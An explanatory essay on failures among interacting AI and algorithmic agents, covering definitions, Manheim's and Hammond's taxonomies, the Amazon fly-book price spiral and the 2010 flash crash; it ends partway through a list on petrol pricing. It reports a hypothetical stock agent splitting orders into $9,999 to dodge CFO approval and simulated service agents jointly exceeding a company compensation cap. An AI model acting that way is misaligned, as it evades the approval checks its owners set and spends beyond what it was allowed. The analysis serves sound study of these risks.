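# Failures among interacting AI agents in real use: what the evidence shows and why few cases are reported

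## What is a multi-agent failure, and when is a system deployed?

AI agents that affect one another can fail in ways that none of them would alone. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and LMU Munich, simulated a customer-service department in which five AI agents (support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation) dealt in turn with one customer who kept coming back. Each agent could pay compensation up to its own limit, and a finance agent reviewed anything larger. The company also capped the total one customer could receive. In 47 of 60 runs the payments exceeded that cap, even though an agent could stay within its own limit every time and the service task could still finish as normal.

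These agents were not entirely blameless. They had the compensation policy and a tool for looking up earlier payments, but under stronger performance pressure they used the tool less and paid more. Still, the company could lose control of total payments without any agent exceeding its own authority.

### Agents, metrics and goals

An *agent* is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and acts, in pursuit of a task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, does not count a system without this loop as an agent. The definition therefore includes a chess engine, a self-driving car, and a pricing bot that checks a rival's price every morning and resets its own, but excludes a language model that answers a single prompt. In a *language-model agent*, a language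 model chooses the actions. Software around the model turns its text into actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model.

A *multi-agent system* is two or more agents, each of which can affect what another does or what information it has. The agents can be connected without anyone having planned it, and they need not exchange messages. For example, two AI assistants that work for different employees form a multi-agent system if they edit the same calendar.

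Designers can rarely give an agent their actual *goal*, so they give it a *metric*, a quantity it can measure and increase. A service agent's metric might be the number of complaints closed, while the goal is to keep customers at a reasonable cost. Increasing the metric usually serves the goal up to a point. *Overoptimisation* means increasing the metric past that point, so that further gains no longer serve the goal or even harm it.

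Several agents can do this jointly. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a simple model in which each agent controls one quantity, x, which is also its metric. The agents share a goal whose value depends on the sum S of their quantities. The value is a + S while S is at or below a threshold T, and a − S once S exceeds T, where a is a constant. Suppose T is 100 and four agents each have an x of 20, so S is 80 and the goal's value is a + 80. If each agent then raises its x to 30, every metric improves by half, but S rises to 120 and the goal's value falls to a − 120. No agent could see the others' quantities, and a single agent at 30 would have been far below the threshold.

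*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical retailer with one agent that keeps shelves full and another that conserves cash. The stock agent over-orders, so the cash agent delays those orders and then requires the chief financial officer to approve any order above $10,000. The stock agent responds by placing many orders for $9,999. Both agents meet their metrics, but the firm loses its bulk discounts and alternates between shortage and surplus.

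### Whose loss makes it a failure?

Manheim defines a multi-agent failure from the point of view of the agent. It occurs when an agent that can do well in some circumstances behaves in a way that hurts its own outcome because of what other agents do. The definition does not require malice, and it does not require the system as a whole to fail. A trading program that buys at a bad price because a rival placed fake orders has failed in this sense, even if the exchange ran perfectly all day. (Manheim sorts such failures into five classes, from accidental steering to outright hijacking of another agent's goal.)

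Other definitions start from the system's rules or from what people intended. Ma and colleagues look for cases where an interaction between agents helped break an organisational rule. They ask for recorded steps that show where the agents interacted, how the interaction contributed and whether the rule had really stopped holding. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, judge failure partly by how people meant the system to behave. They can therefore count collusion between sellers' agents as a failure because it removes the competition the market was meant to provide, even though the agents may all gain.

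Regulators have long had to deal with cases of this kind, in which outsiders bear the harm. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) told US brokerage firms to adopt procedures on "self-trades", in which orders from one firm unintentionally meet in the market and the firm trades with itself. Neither of the firm's algorithms has to lose money, but the trades enter the public record as if two parties had agreed on a price. A release from the SEC, the US securities regulator, reports that in a number of instances self-trades made up a material share of a security's daily volume, such as over 5%. Rule-makers generally treat trades between a firm's unrelated algorithms as genuine, so whether a self-trade counts as a failure depends on which algorithms they treat as a single unit.

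In the compensation case, the same 60 runs contain 47 failures or none, depending on the definition. If each service agent's goal is a satisfied customer and a closed complaint, every agent did well, and nothing failed on Manheim's definition. On the definition that Ma and colleagues use, the 47 runs are failures because they broke the company's rule, which the system was supposed to preserve. The customer, an outsider, benefited. An analyst could make Manheim's definition count these failures by adding the company's budget to each agent's goal, but that would be a choice made after the fact.

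A test that doesn't specify whose loss matters is more useful for counting cases. Under this test, a failure is multi-agent if it disappears or becomes clearly smaller when the other agents are removed, or when they are left running but the links are cut. Hammond and colleagues draw a similar boundary around their subject, leaving out any risk that "could arise in essentially the same way" with a single AI system.

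This isolation test can mislead when an agent does a necessary part of the work, because removing that agent breaks the task even if the interaction was not at fault. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a data-analysis system in which one agent finds the data and another analyses it. With either agent removed, the system produced no meaningful output in 243 to 280 instances. Those failures came from a missing part, so they are not evidence about interaction. A fair test needs a substitute, such as correct inputs prepared in advance or a single agent that does the whole job.

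*When to Use Subagents* (2026) makes the single-agent comparison on four benchmarks. On tasks made up of long chains of dependent steps, the multi-agent methods were far more prone to deadlock, with agents stuck in circular waits. The single agent's work got worse as its context, the text it must keep in view, grew longer. So the deadlocks pass the isolation test, but removing the other agents also introduces new failures, and comparing only success rates would not separate the two.

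The right comparison for the compensation case is a single agent that handles all five contacts and can see its own earlier payments. If that agent breaks the cap just as often, the failure comes from neglecting the payment history, not from having several agents. In a related test, Ma and colleagues repaired the workflow's controls, kept the agents, and saw no breach of the cap in 20 new runs. This is good evidence that the workflow allowed the failure, but weaker evidence that a single agent would have avoided it. The retest also used only one model, while the original runs used ten.

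The test also excludes some failures that appear in published lists. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues include "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses. If two such agents independently misread the same chart, each would have made the mistake alone, so the misreading itself is not a multi-agent failure. It would be a multi-agent failure if the second agent had the right answer and dropped it after seeing the first agent's.

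The test is also hard to run. Language-model agents behave differently from run to run, so a single rerun without the failure shows little. Researchers can repeat the comparison many times in a simulation, but a company cannot replay a past incident with some of its agents removed. For systems in use, investigators have to judge what would have happened from the *trace*, the record of each agent's messages, actions and, if it was kept, reasoning.

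### Five settings

A system is *deployed* when it runs with real tools, users, money or third parties. Both "deployment" and "testing" cover very different conditions. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report recommends moving from simulation through an isolated sandbox and a small pilot to full deployment, and their 2026 report sorts working systems by who governs the agents. Together, the two schemes suggest five settings, and evidence from one setting does not automatically apply to another.

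In a *simulation*, real agents act in an artificial environment. Researchers can change one condition at a time, repeat the run, and read every message, so simulations are good for showing that a failure can happen and what makes it more likely. They are poor evidence of how often it happens in real use, because simulated environments tend to have fewer tools and tidier information than a workplace and to run for less time, and some failures appear only after agents have had time to adapt to one another.

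Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which is larger where the simulation is less faithful. This doesn't work for the compensation case, because multiplying its 78% rate by 1.3 already gives more than 100%. The simulation may also overstate the real rate in that case, since Ma and colleagues designed their scenarios to make particular risks visible and included an opportunistic customer in this one. Finding no failures doesn't prove much either, since sixty runs without one are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of nearly 5%.

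*Laboratory training and testing with real tools* is closer to real use. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested interacting agents for two weeks while simulating hostile behaviour towards them. According to a press report reposted on SoylentNews, agents in such tests use email and chat services such as Discord, and in one case they exchanged messages for at least nine days. Such tests can reveal what agents do with working software, including behaviour that a simulation's author did not think to model. But how often the agents fail depends heavily on how hard the testers push them. If containment fails, agents in a laboratory may also reach third parties outside it, and such a case has real victims. It still needs the label "laboratory" because the agents were there for training or testing and no customer was relying on them.

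*One organisation's production system* is the first setting with ordinary users and ordinary work. A single owner controls every agent, as when a coordinating agent assigns jobs to specialised ones across a company's departments. This is the best place to measure a true failure rate, because the owner could in principle log everything. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the owner publishes, and a good record in a tightly controlled system is weak evidence about looser ones. Reid and colleagues point out in their 2025 report that the extra human supervision in pilots can also hide coordination problems that appear once the supervisors step back.

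When *several organisations run agents under agreed rules*, for example on a marketplace or shared platform, the agents act for owners who want different things. Evidence from these settings can show failures caused by conflicting incentives, which a single owner might have designed away. Finding the cause is harder because each organisation controls only its own agents and may hold only their traces. Unless the platform keeps a shared log, an investigator may see only one side of an exchange between agents.

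On the *open internet*, unrelated agents interact with no common authority over them. Moltbook, a social platform for bots, drew much attention to this kind of contact in 2026. This setting provides the most direct evidence of what happens when such agents meet. A case from it can establish that something happened, but not how often it happens. Rates are harder to estimate here than in any other setting because nobody has a full list of the agents or a complete record of their interactions, and an apparent person may be a program.

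A system's setting can also change without its owner deciding anything. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may build a service for human customers and believe it governs every agent involved, until a customer sends their own agent to talk to the service.

### Three explanations for the few reported cases

There are three possible explanations for why few multi-agent failures in deployed systems have been published. The first is that agents seldom interact, so little can go wrong. This is low *exposure*, where exposure is the amount of interaction between agents, counted in a stated unit such as systems, runs or agent-hours. Hammond and colleagues called groups of advanced agents "still relatively rare" in 2025, and the Australian study found planned coordination between agents rare in mid-2026. The second is a low *failure rate*, the share of that exposure in which a multi-agent failure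 occurs. Agents may interact in settings so simple or so controlled that failures seldom follow, such as the automated warehouses Hammond and colleagues mention. The third is that failures happen but are not made public, either because nobody recognises them as failures (a low *detection rate*) or because those who do recognise them don't report them (a low *reporting rate*). Manheim already held in 2018 that such failures were occurring "largely unnoticed". The number of published cases is roughly the product of all four quantities, so very different combinations can produce the same number. A million runs with one failure per thousand, a tenth of them noticed and a twentieth of those made public, yield five published cases. Ten thousand runs with the same failure rate also yield five if people notice every failure and publish half.

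## How can agents that each work as intended fail together?

How often interacting agents fail depends on how the failures come about. Most of the theory starts with a single agent that optimizes its metric too far, because a group of agents can fail in the same way even when none of them optimizes very hard.

### How one agent pushes a metric too far

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. People now apply the term "Goodhart's law" to almost any measure that becomes unreliable when it is made a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) tried to separate the mechanisms that cause this, and Manheim's work on multi-agent failures builds on four of them.

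The mildest is *noise in the metric*. Suppose the metric equals the goal plus some random error. An agent that picks the option with the highest score then picks partly for the goal and partly for lucky error. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. If the goal and the error are independent, bell-shaped, centred on zero and equally spread, an option is worth half its score on average, so higher-scoring options still tend to be better.

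*Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a designer who knows how noisy the metric is can discount the score. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critical reply to an early version of the list, doubts that Goodhart's law was originally about noise. That doubt seems right for ordinary noise like this, where results fall short of the score but pursuing the metric never works against the goal.

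*A model that omits what matters at the extremes* can do more damage. Suppose a shop's agent learns from past data that each dollar of daily advertising, between $0 and $10, brings in about a dollar of profit. The true profit is x − 0.01x², where x is the daily spending. At $10 the agent's straight line is off by only $1, so nothing looks wrong. But true profit peaks at $25 when the shop spends $50, and falls to zero when it spends $100. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as the familiar machine-learning mistake of fitting too simple a curve. The omitted terms are tiny in the range the data cover, but pursuing the metric moves the system into a range where they dominate.

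In a *change of regime*, the relationship changes beyond some boundary, so even a perfect fit to the old data doesn't help there. For example, a wind gauge may read low once the wind exceeds the speeds it can handle. Someone who has learned how its readings relate to storm damage will then underestimate the damage from the strongest storms. *Embedded Agency* describes failures at the extremes as harder to anticipate than noise, because the change is sharp and often comes without warning.

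An agent can also have a *wrong causal model*, so that its own action breaks the relationship it relied on. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a builder uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. The model may be entirely accurate, but putting up enough windmills in one area slows the wind there.

Manheim and Garrabrant count the omitted terms and the change of regime as one form, and add an "adversarial" form in which another agent with different goals causes the collapse. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. Manheim's multi-agent paper partly answers this objection by dividing cases involving other agents into five classes.

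### Manheim's five classes

In *accidental steering*, the class closest to the single-agent failures, several agents together move a system into a state where one of those failures happens, although none of them could or would have done so alone. Manheim's example is overfishing. Each fleet sees only its local fish, but the total catch passes a threshold, and the whole population collapses and recovers very slowly.

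His threshold model is more revealing when only some of the agents raise their output. In an example with three agents, the value of their shared goal is the sum of their outputs if that sum is 10 or less, and minus the sum if it is more than 10. When each agent's output is 3, the value is 9. If any one agent raises its output to 4, the value rises to 10. If two do, the sum is 11 and the value falls to minus 11. If all three do, the value is minus 12. Each agent made a change that would have helped if the others had not changed their output.

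This also makes it hard to assign blame. After all three agents have moved, returning any one of them to 3 still leaves the value at minus 11. An investigator who replayed the failure and corrected one agent at a time would therefore find none of them at fault.

The failure also happens only if the agents move at about the same time or can't see the shared value until later. If they moved one after another and checked the shared value each time, the second to move would see it drop from 10 to minus 11 and could step back. A limit of 3⅓ on each agent would prevent the failure, but only someone who knows both the threshold and the number of agents can set that limit. The service agents in the compensation case also had individual limits, but these did not add up to the company's cap.

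*Coordination failure* happens when agents clash even though their goals are compatible. In Manheim's main model, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, and each agent's share equals its bid divided by the sum of all bids. An agent can't use what it spends on bidding to make use of the resource. The goal depends on what all the agents together get from the resource.

Suppose two agents each have 10 units of money. Manheim leaves the payoff open, so take an agent's output to be its share of the resource times the money it has left. Each agent's metric is its own output, the goal is the total, and bids are whole numbers. Each agent in turn makes the bid that is best for its own metric:

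| Step | First agent's bid | Second agent's bid | First agent's output | Second agent's output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| First agent raises its bid | 2 | 1 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Second agent responds | 2 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| First agent responds | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The bidding stops there because neither agent can gain by changing its bid. Each still has half the resource, as at the start, but they have lost 2 units of output to the contest. Manheim compares this to scientists who spend so much effort competing for grants that they have less left for research.

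He also claims that coordination "can in general be considered impossible", which is much too strong. He cites Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about how voters can manipulate elections, which is a problem for voters who want different outcomes. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents who share a goal and can communicate can coordinate easily if one announces what it will do and the others follow. Nobody has a reason to lie. The two bidders above could agree to bid 1 each if they cared about the total.

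In *adversarial optimisation*, one agent exploits a gap in another's model. Manheim mentions chess engines that learn which openings an opponent handles worst. He also describes how Enron exploited electricity markets whose software optimises production and prices by known criteria. According to Manheim, the owner of a power plant or power line can legally schedule maintenance so that the software sets prices that favour the owner.

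One of his models for this class adds an opponent to the noise problem. The victim wants a high true value but sees only a noisy reading. Some options are noisier than others, and the opponent can see which. For example, a purchasing agent might always buy from the supplier with the best average rating. If a dishonest seller opens fifty new shops and gets three reviews for each, a few of the shops will have perfect averages by luck, and the agent will buy from them. The ratings are all real, and the agent is doing what its designers asked.

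In *input spoofing and filtering*, by contrast, the opponent tampers with the evidence. It can post false reviews or place exchange orders it means to cancel. It can also hide true evidence, for example by trading in private venues where other programs can't see the trades. This filtering can work even where false data would be impossible to create or easy to spot.

*Goal co-option* is the crudest class. The opponent controls the computer or data that the victim depends on, and uses this control to change the victim's reward, its outputs or the labels it learns from.

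Only accidental steering and coordination failure fully fit the description of agents that each work as intended but fail together. In adversarial optimisation and spoofing, both programs may run as designed, but someone designed one to exploit the other. After goal co-option, the victim no longer works as intended. The attacker in these three hostile classes may also be a person. Rewriting an agent's reward function belongs in a count of multi-agent failures only if the attacker is also an agent, and is an ordinary security breach if a person does it.

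Manheim adds that payments between agents can create or worsen any of these failures. He and Garrabrant retell the supposedly historical story of British authorities in India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a coordinating agent rewards other agents for each complaint they close, those agents could open complaints just to close them.

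### The $23 million book about flies

The best-known real case of accidental steering involves two very simple programs. In 2011 a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that the site listed fifteen used copies starting at $35.54 and two new copies starting at $1,730,045.91.

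Eisen tracked the prices of the two new copies and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Together, the two changes raised both prices by about 26.8% a day, so they doubled roughly every three days.

On the first day, bordeebook's price was 1.270589 times $1,730,045.91, or about $2.2 million. Ten rounds multiply that by 10.78 to give $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), relaying a CNN report, says Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, so the figures fit one round a day.

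On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. Getting from $134.97 to the peak takes about 51 rounds, so if the spiral began near that price and kept the same pace, it ran for about seven weeks before anyone stepped in. Sources differ on who did. UPI (2011) reports Eisen's guess that an Amazon employee corrected the prices by hand, while The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath.

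Neither rule is foolish by itself. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath's program would stay at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small amount. Bordeebook's rule is more puzzling, since a seller who always charges more than a visible rival should rarely sell anything. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook didn't have the book. Because it had a much longer record of good reviews, a trusting customer might order from it anyway. It would then buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so its price had to be high enough to cover that cost.

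The prices rose because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If both sellers had undercut each other by profnath's margin, the product would have been 0.9966 and prices would have fallen by a third of a percent per round. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the increase, but Eisen notes that neither had such a check.

This is a multi-agent failure by the isolation test, since the spiral disappears if either program's price stays fixed. It's harder to call it overoptimisation. Manheim cites the case alongside his threshold model as a sign that runaway behaviour is possible even in the simplest systems, but neither program optimised anything. Each multiplied one number by a constant, without measuring its profit or trying other prices to see which did better.

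One could defend Manheim's reading by arguing that the sellers used the rival's price as a stand-in for the book's worth, and that it stopped reflecting that worth as prices rose. This argument has some merit. Both rules relied on a wrong causal model, much like the windmill builder's, because they treated the rival's price as a fact about the market when it was partly a response to the program's own price.

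The book case is better described as a feedback loop than as overoptimisation. The sellers' mistake was in choosing the pricing rule. Overoptimisation needs something that pushes a metric upward because higher counts as better, and neither program treated a higher price as better. When profnath's price fell by more than 99.99%, bordeebook's program followed it down just as it had followed it up. Anyone who searched only for agents optimising a bad metric would miss this case.

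The damage was small, as far as anyone knows, because the two sellers only priced themselves out of selling one book. According to Manheim, readers who commented on Eisen's post suggested that people could abuse such programs to get discounts, since the programs copy whatever prices others quote. Listing a copy at a very low price only to drag a rival's price down would be input spoofing rather than accidental steering.

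### Sorting failures by what the agents want

Hammond and colleagues, whose 2025 taxonomy is the most detailed so far, find Manheim's approach helpful but think overoptimisation can't neatly capture everything that goes wrong between agents. They start instead by asking whether the agents have the same goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues simulated drivers making way for emergency vehicles. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right, following a US convention, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian one. This pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only 2 of 40. Each agent followed a good rule, but together they blocked the road. Hammond and colleagues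 built the conflict into the training, so the failure rate doesn't indicate how often this would happen on real roads.

*Conflict* covers cooperation failures among agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. The term is broader here than in everyday use and includes any outcome the agents could have replaced with one that was better for at least one of them and worse for none. One example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If many assistants do this, the restaurants look full and hardly anyone can get a table, even among the users whose assistants started it.

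*Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, such as when pricing programs keep fuel prices high. Manheim's classification has no category for it because colluding sellers don't necessarily harm themselves.

A failure's category in one scheme does not determine its category in the other. The bidding contest in the table is conflict if each agent's objective is only its own output. It is miscoordination if both agents' objective is the total and their own output is just the metric their designers gave them. The bids and the waste are the same in both cases. An investigator can read a simple program's objective in its code, but when the agent is a language model with a page of written instructions, it may not be obvious which label applies.

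Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination among agents that share a goal to ease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing goals that clash with what people want. Manheim expects more sophisticated agents to trigger more failures of every kind, so the two works disagree about miscoordination.

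Beside the three failure modes, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, which can lead to failure whatever the agents want:

- *Information asymmetries*: one agent lacks something that another knows. In the threshold model, no agent can see the others' outputs.
- *Network effects*: a small change in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, can change how the whole group behaves.
- *Selection pressures*: training, or the choices of the people who deploy agents, can favour undesirable behaviour.
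- *Destabilising dynamics*: agents that adapt to one another can create feedback loops, as the two booksellers did.
- *Commitment and trust*: agents that can't make believable promises miss out on deals that would help them all. Two selfish bidders would both be better off at 1 each, but either would gain by breaking the agreement.
- *Emergent agency*: harmless systems can combine into a group with goals or abilities that none of its members has.
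- *Multi-agent security*: connected agents give attackers new ways in.

A case can involve a risk factor without fitting any of the three failure modes. Hammond and colleagues' table of cases lists the 2010 flash crash, a sudden plunge in US share prices, under network effects and destabilising dynamics, but under no failure mode. The fly book case should be classified the same way. It fits none of the failure modes because the sellers' programs weren't trying to cooperate, weren't colluding, and weren't in conflict over anything that the price spiral settled.

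### Are these failures unavoidable?

Manheim argues that failures of this kind are inevitable. Every agent acts on a simplified model, because the real system has far too many possible states to represent in full. Other agents make this problem much worse. In Texas Hold'em poker, adding a third player multiplies the number of possible deals by about a thousand, and each player must also work out what the others' bets reveal and whether they are bluffing. Manheim concludes from a theorem by Conant and Ashby that any attempt to control a system more complex than one's model of it will be imperfect. Optimisation also moves the system away from the states in which the agent learned its model, so the model's errors grow.

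All of this is plausible, and it establishes that the agents will go wrong in some situations, but not how often those situations arise. In the three-agent threshold model, suppose each agent independently moves from 3 to 4 with a probability of 10%. The failure occurs when two or more of them move, which happens 2.8% of the time. If the probability is 50%, the failure occurs half the time. The agents know equally little about one another in both cases, yet the failure rate differs by a factor of about 18.

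The argument also doesn't establish how bad a failure will be. The drop from 10 to minus 11 is an assumption of the model. If value instead fell by one for every unit above 10, three agents at 4 each would still achieve 8. That is only 1 less than where they started, a loss most companies would never notice.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of over-optimising a single metric depends on how likely very large gaps between the metric and the goal are. If they are likely enough (a "long tail"), over-optimising the metric can harm the goal. Otherwise, it may be merely useless. Every metric in the analysis is imperfect, so a designer can't predict which outcome to expect just from knowing that a metric is imperfect.

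A simplified model is also harmless when the things it omits don't affect what the agent does, or when a limit contains the effect. If bordeebook's program had refused to charge more than $200, its price would have stopped there, even with an equally crude model of its rival. Manheim himself mentions a formal safety model for self-driving cars, which is possible because people understand the physics of collisions very well. Such a model has to keep the cars from hitting things, which doesn't require predicting everything that other drivers will do.

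Manheim's best reply would be that limiting each agent doesn't necessarily keep their combined output below a dangerous threshold. One way to restrain an agent is to have it settle for a good-enough result. Manheim grants that this can help prevent accidental overoptimisation, but he doesn't think it protects against failures of the system as a whole. Even if each agent stops at a modest output of 4, three of them together still break the threshold. Someone has to set the limits based on the total, and when the agents belong to different owners, there may be no one to do that. This is a good reason to expect multi-agent failures to be harder to prevent than single-agent ones, but it doesn't show that they are inevitable.

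Manheim is also inconsistent on this point. He calls the failures inevitable but concludes that they are "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated", and he thought the damage would be limited because the agents of the time were rudimentary. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, an essay on the single-agent forms, makes a more careful distinction. It accepts that noise is unavoidable when an agent optimises a fixed metric without constraint, but holds that the resulting mistakes "should be avoidable" because people already know what causes them.

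The two statements are compatible if "inevitable" means only that some failure will happen eventually, while someone who foresees a particular failure can prevent it. That is probably true, but very modest. Even if only one interaction in a million goes wrong, independently of the rest, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million interactions, and at least one is almost certain in ten million.

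## What have trading and pricing algorithms done to one another?

Programs that trade shares or set prices affected one another in real markets long before language-model agents existed. They do much of the trading. In US metals futures, automated orders rose from 54.1% to 67.6% of volume between two counts by the futures regulator (CFTC, 2019). Traders noticed one failure involving these programs within minutes, but economists took years to find another.

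### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on May 6, 2010, a mutual-fund group began using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC and SEC, the program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

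This rule uses volume as a sign of how many buyers there are, but volume also includes trades between firms that intend to sell again seconds later. If two such firms trade the same 1,000 contracts between themselves ten times, volume rises by 10,000 and the program sells 900 more contracts, although no new buyer wants to hold them.

The figures suggest that much of the volume was of this kind. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes. If it kept to 9%, about 390,000 contracts changed hands then. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used the exchange's records of every E-mini trade, with the accounts on both sides, to study the market's short-term intermediaries, which buy and sell all day but hold little for long. The most active of these are high-frequency traders, whose programs can react in a fraction of a second. Together, the intermediaries never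 held more than 6,000 contracts net, so although they could pass contracts around quickly, they could absorb only a small part of the order. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market.

Meanwhile, the number of contracts that traders were offering to buy fell from about 100,000 in the morning to less than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 some four minutes later, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the investigation. The price fell by more than 5%. Yet the offers closest to the current price held steady for most of the afternoon, and the gap between buying and selling prices stayed narrow even during the fall. A program monitoring only those signals would therefore have detected no problem.

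At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. The selling program kept running, and by 2:51 it had sold the remaining 40,000 contracts as the market rose. It sold more during the recovery than during the fall, and in about half the time. The sell order alone can't have been enough to crash the market, since the program did no such damage once buyers had returned.

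Many individual shares had yet to reach their lowest prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and some shares sold for a penny. Procter & Gamble was down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next, then rose by more than 25% within five minutes. Berman estimated that $25 million of buying at the 23% discount would have stopped the fall, but nobody bought that much.

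Some trading firms told the investigators that they had stopped buying because they had hit their own limits on losses, risk or position size. Others said they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error, and decided not to trade until they knew. Each firm had a good reason to stop, and a risk limit is a safeguard that a careful designer would give an agent. But when many firms stopped at once, hardly any buyers were left.

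Berman blamed much of the disorder on differences in when these private pauses started and how they worked. The SEC's first remedy was a shared pause, in which every exchange stops trading a stock that moves 10% or more within five minutes. About a dozen stocks triggered it in its first few months.

### How much of the crash came from interaction?

The regulators' staff gave interaction between traders a central role in their explanation. In Berman's account, the sell order did its damage by changing how other traders behaved, and this change took a few minutes to spread through the market. Their reactions made the order go through much faster than anyone might have expected, because the program had no limit on price or speed. He rejects both the view that high-frequency traders started the selling and the view that they steadied the market. Seventeen of these firms made up 40% to 50% of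 the dollar volume in shares, about as much as on the surrounding days, and in the 15 minutes before 2:45 they became net sellers along with everyone else.

The order wasn't the only cause, even according to regulators. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, found "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe that had unsettled markets all day. The number of contracts that traders were offering to buy had roughly halved before the order began, so reactions to the order can't explain that part of the decline.

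Kirilenko and colleagues give less weight to changes in the programs' behaviour. They compared second-by-second trading on 6 May with the three days before and found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes the same way during the crash as they had on those days. Slower intermediaries, which they call market makers, did change their trading pattern. Kirilenko and colleagues favour the explanation that intermediaries can hold only so much, so a large enough sale forces prices down even without bad news. This could also happen in a market run entirely by people. In a 2014 version of the paper, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

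Interaction could still have played a large role, because a fixed rule can be harmless in some market conditions and damaging in others. The two booksellers' programs on Amazon also applied the same multipliers every day as their prices climbed into the millions.

CME Group, which owns the exchange where E-minis trade, disputed that the E-mini market caused the crash. *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), a blog post that quotes the company's response, describes the order as genuine hedging by a manager with a $75 billion portfolio. In its own account, CME Group pointed to a mismatch between stock exchanges. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a falling share, orders went to other exchanges that had fewer buyers and no equivalent rule. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini pause ended.

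CME had an obvious interest in blaming other exchanges, but individual shares did keep collapsing after the futures market had begun to recover. If CME is right, this was also a failure of interaction, though between the exchanges' safety rules rather than between trading programs. But the firms that Berman's colleagues interviewed said the New York slowdowns had worried them without stopping them from trading or sending orders elsewhere.

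Researchers have also disagreed about what the selling program did. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market-data company, claimed the program never placed orders for immediate sale, which would mean it sold only when buyers accepted its prices. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. They also argue that the usual link between E-minis and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down, so buyers in one market no longer supported prices in the other.

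The crash passes an adapted version of the isolation test. Because a market can't exist without other traders, the test compares the crash with the same sale when buyers stay in the market, and the second half of the order comes close to that. The evidence for interaction is strongest for the speed of the fall and the absurd prices in single shares. It is weaker for the initial decline, which a nervous market and a very large seller might have produced on their own.

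### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

Pricing programs can also harm buyers while appearing to work normally. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The software takes in costs, sales and rivals' prices, tries out prices, and favours those that earned more in the past. German law makes petrol prices public, which gave the economists detailed data and also lets each station's software track rivals' prices at all times.

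No public list shows which stations use the software, so the economists had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the four economists, explain how. For each station, they measured four things that the software should change:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes
- how strongly its price reacted to changes in the cost of crude oil
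- how strongly its price reacted to local weather

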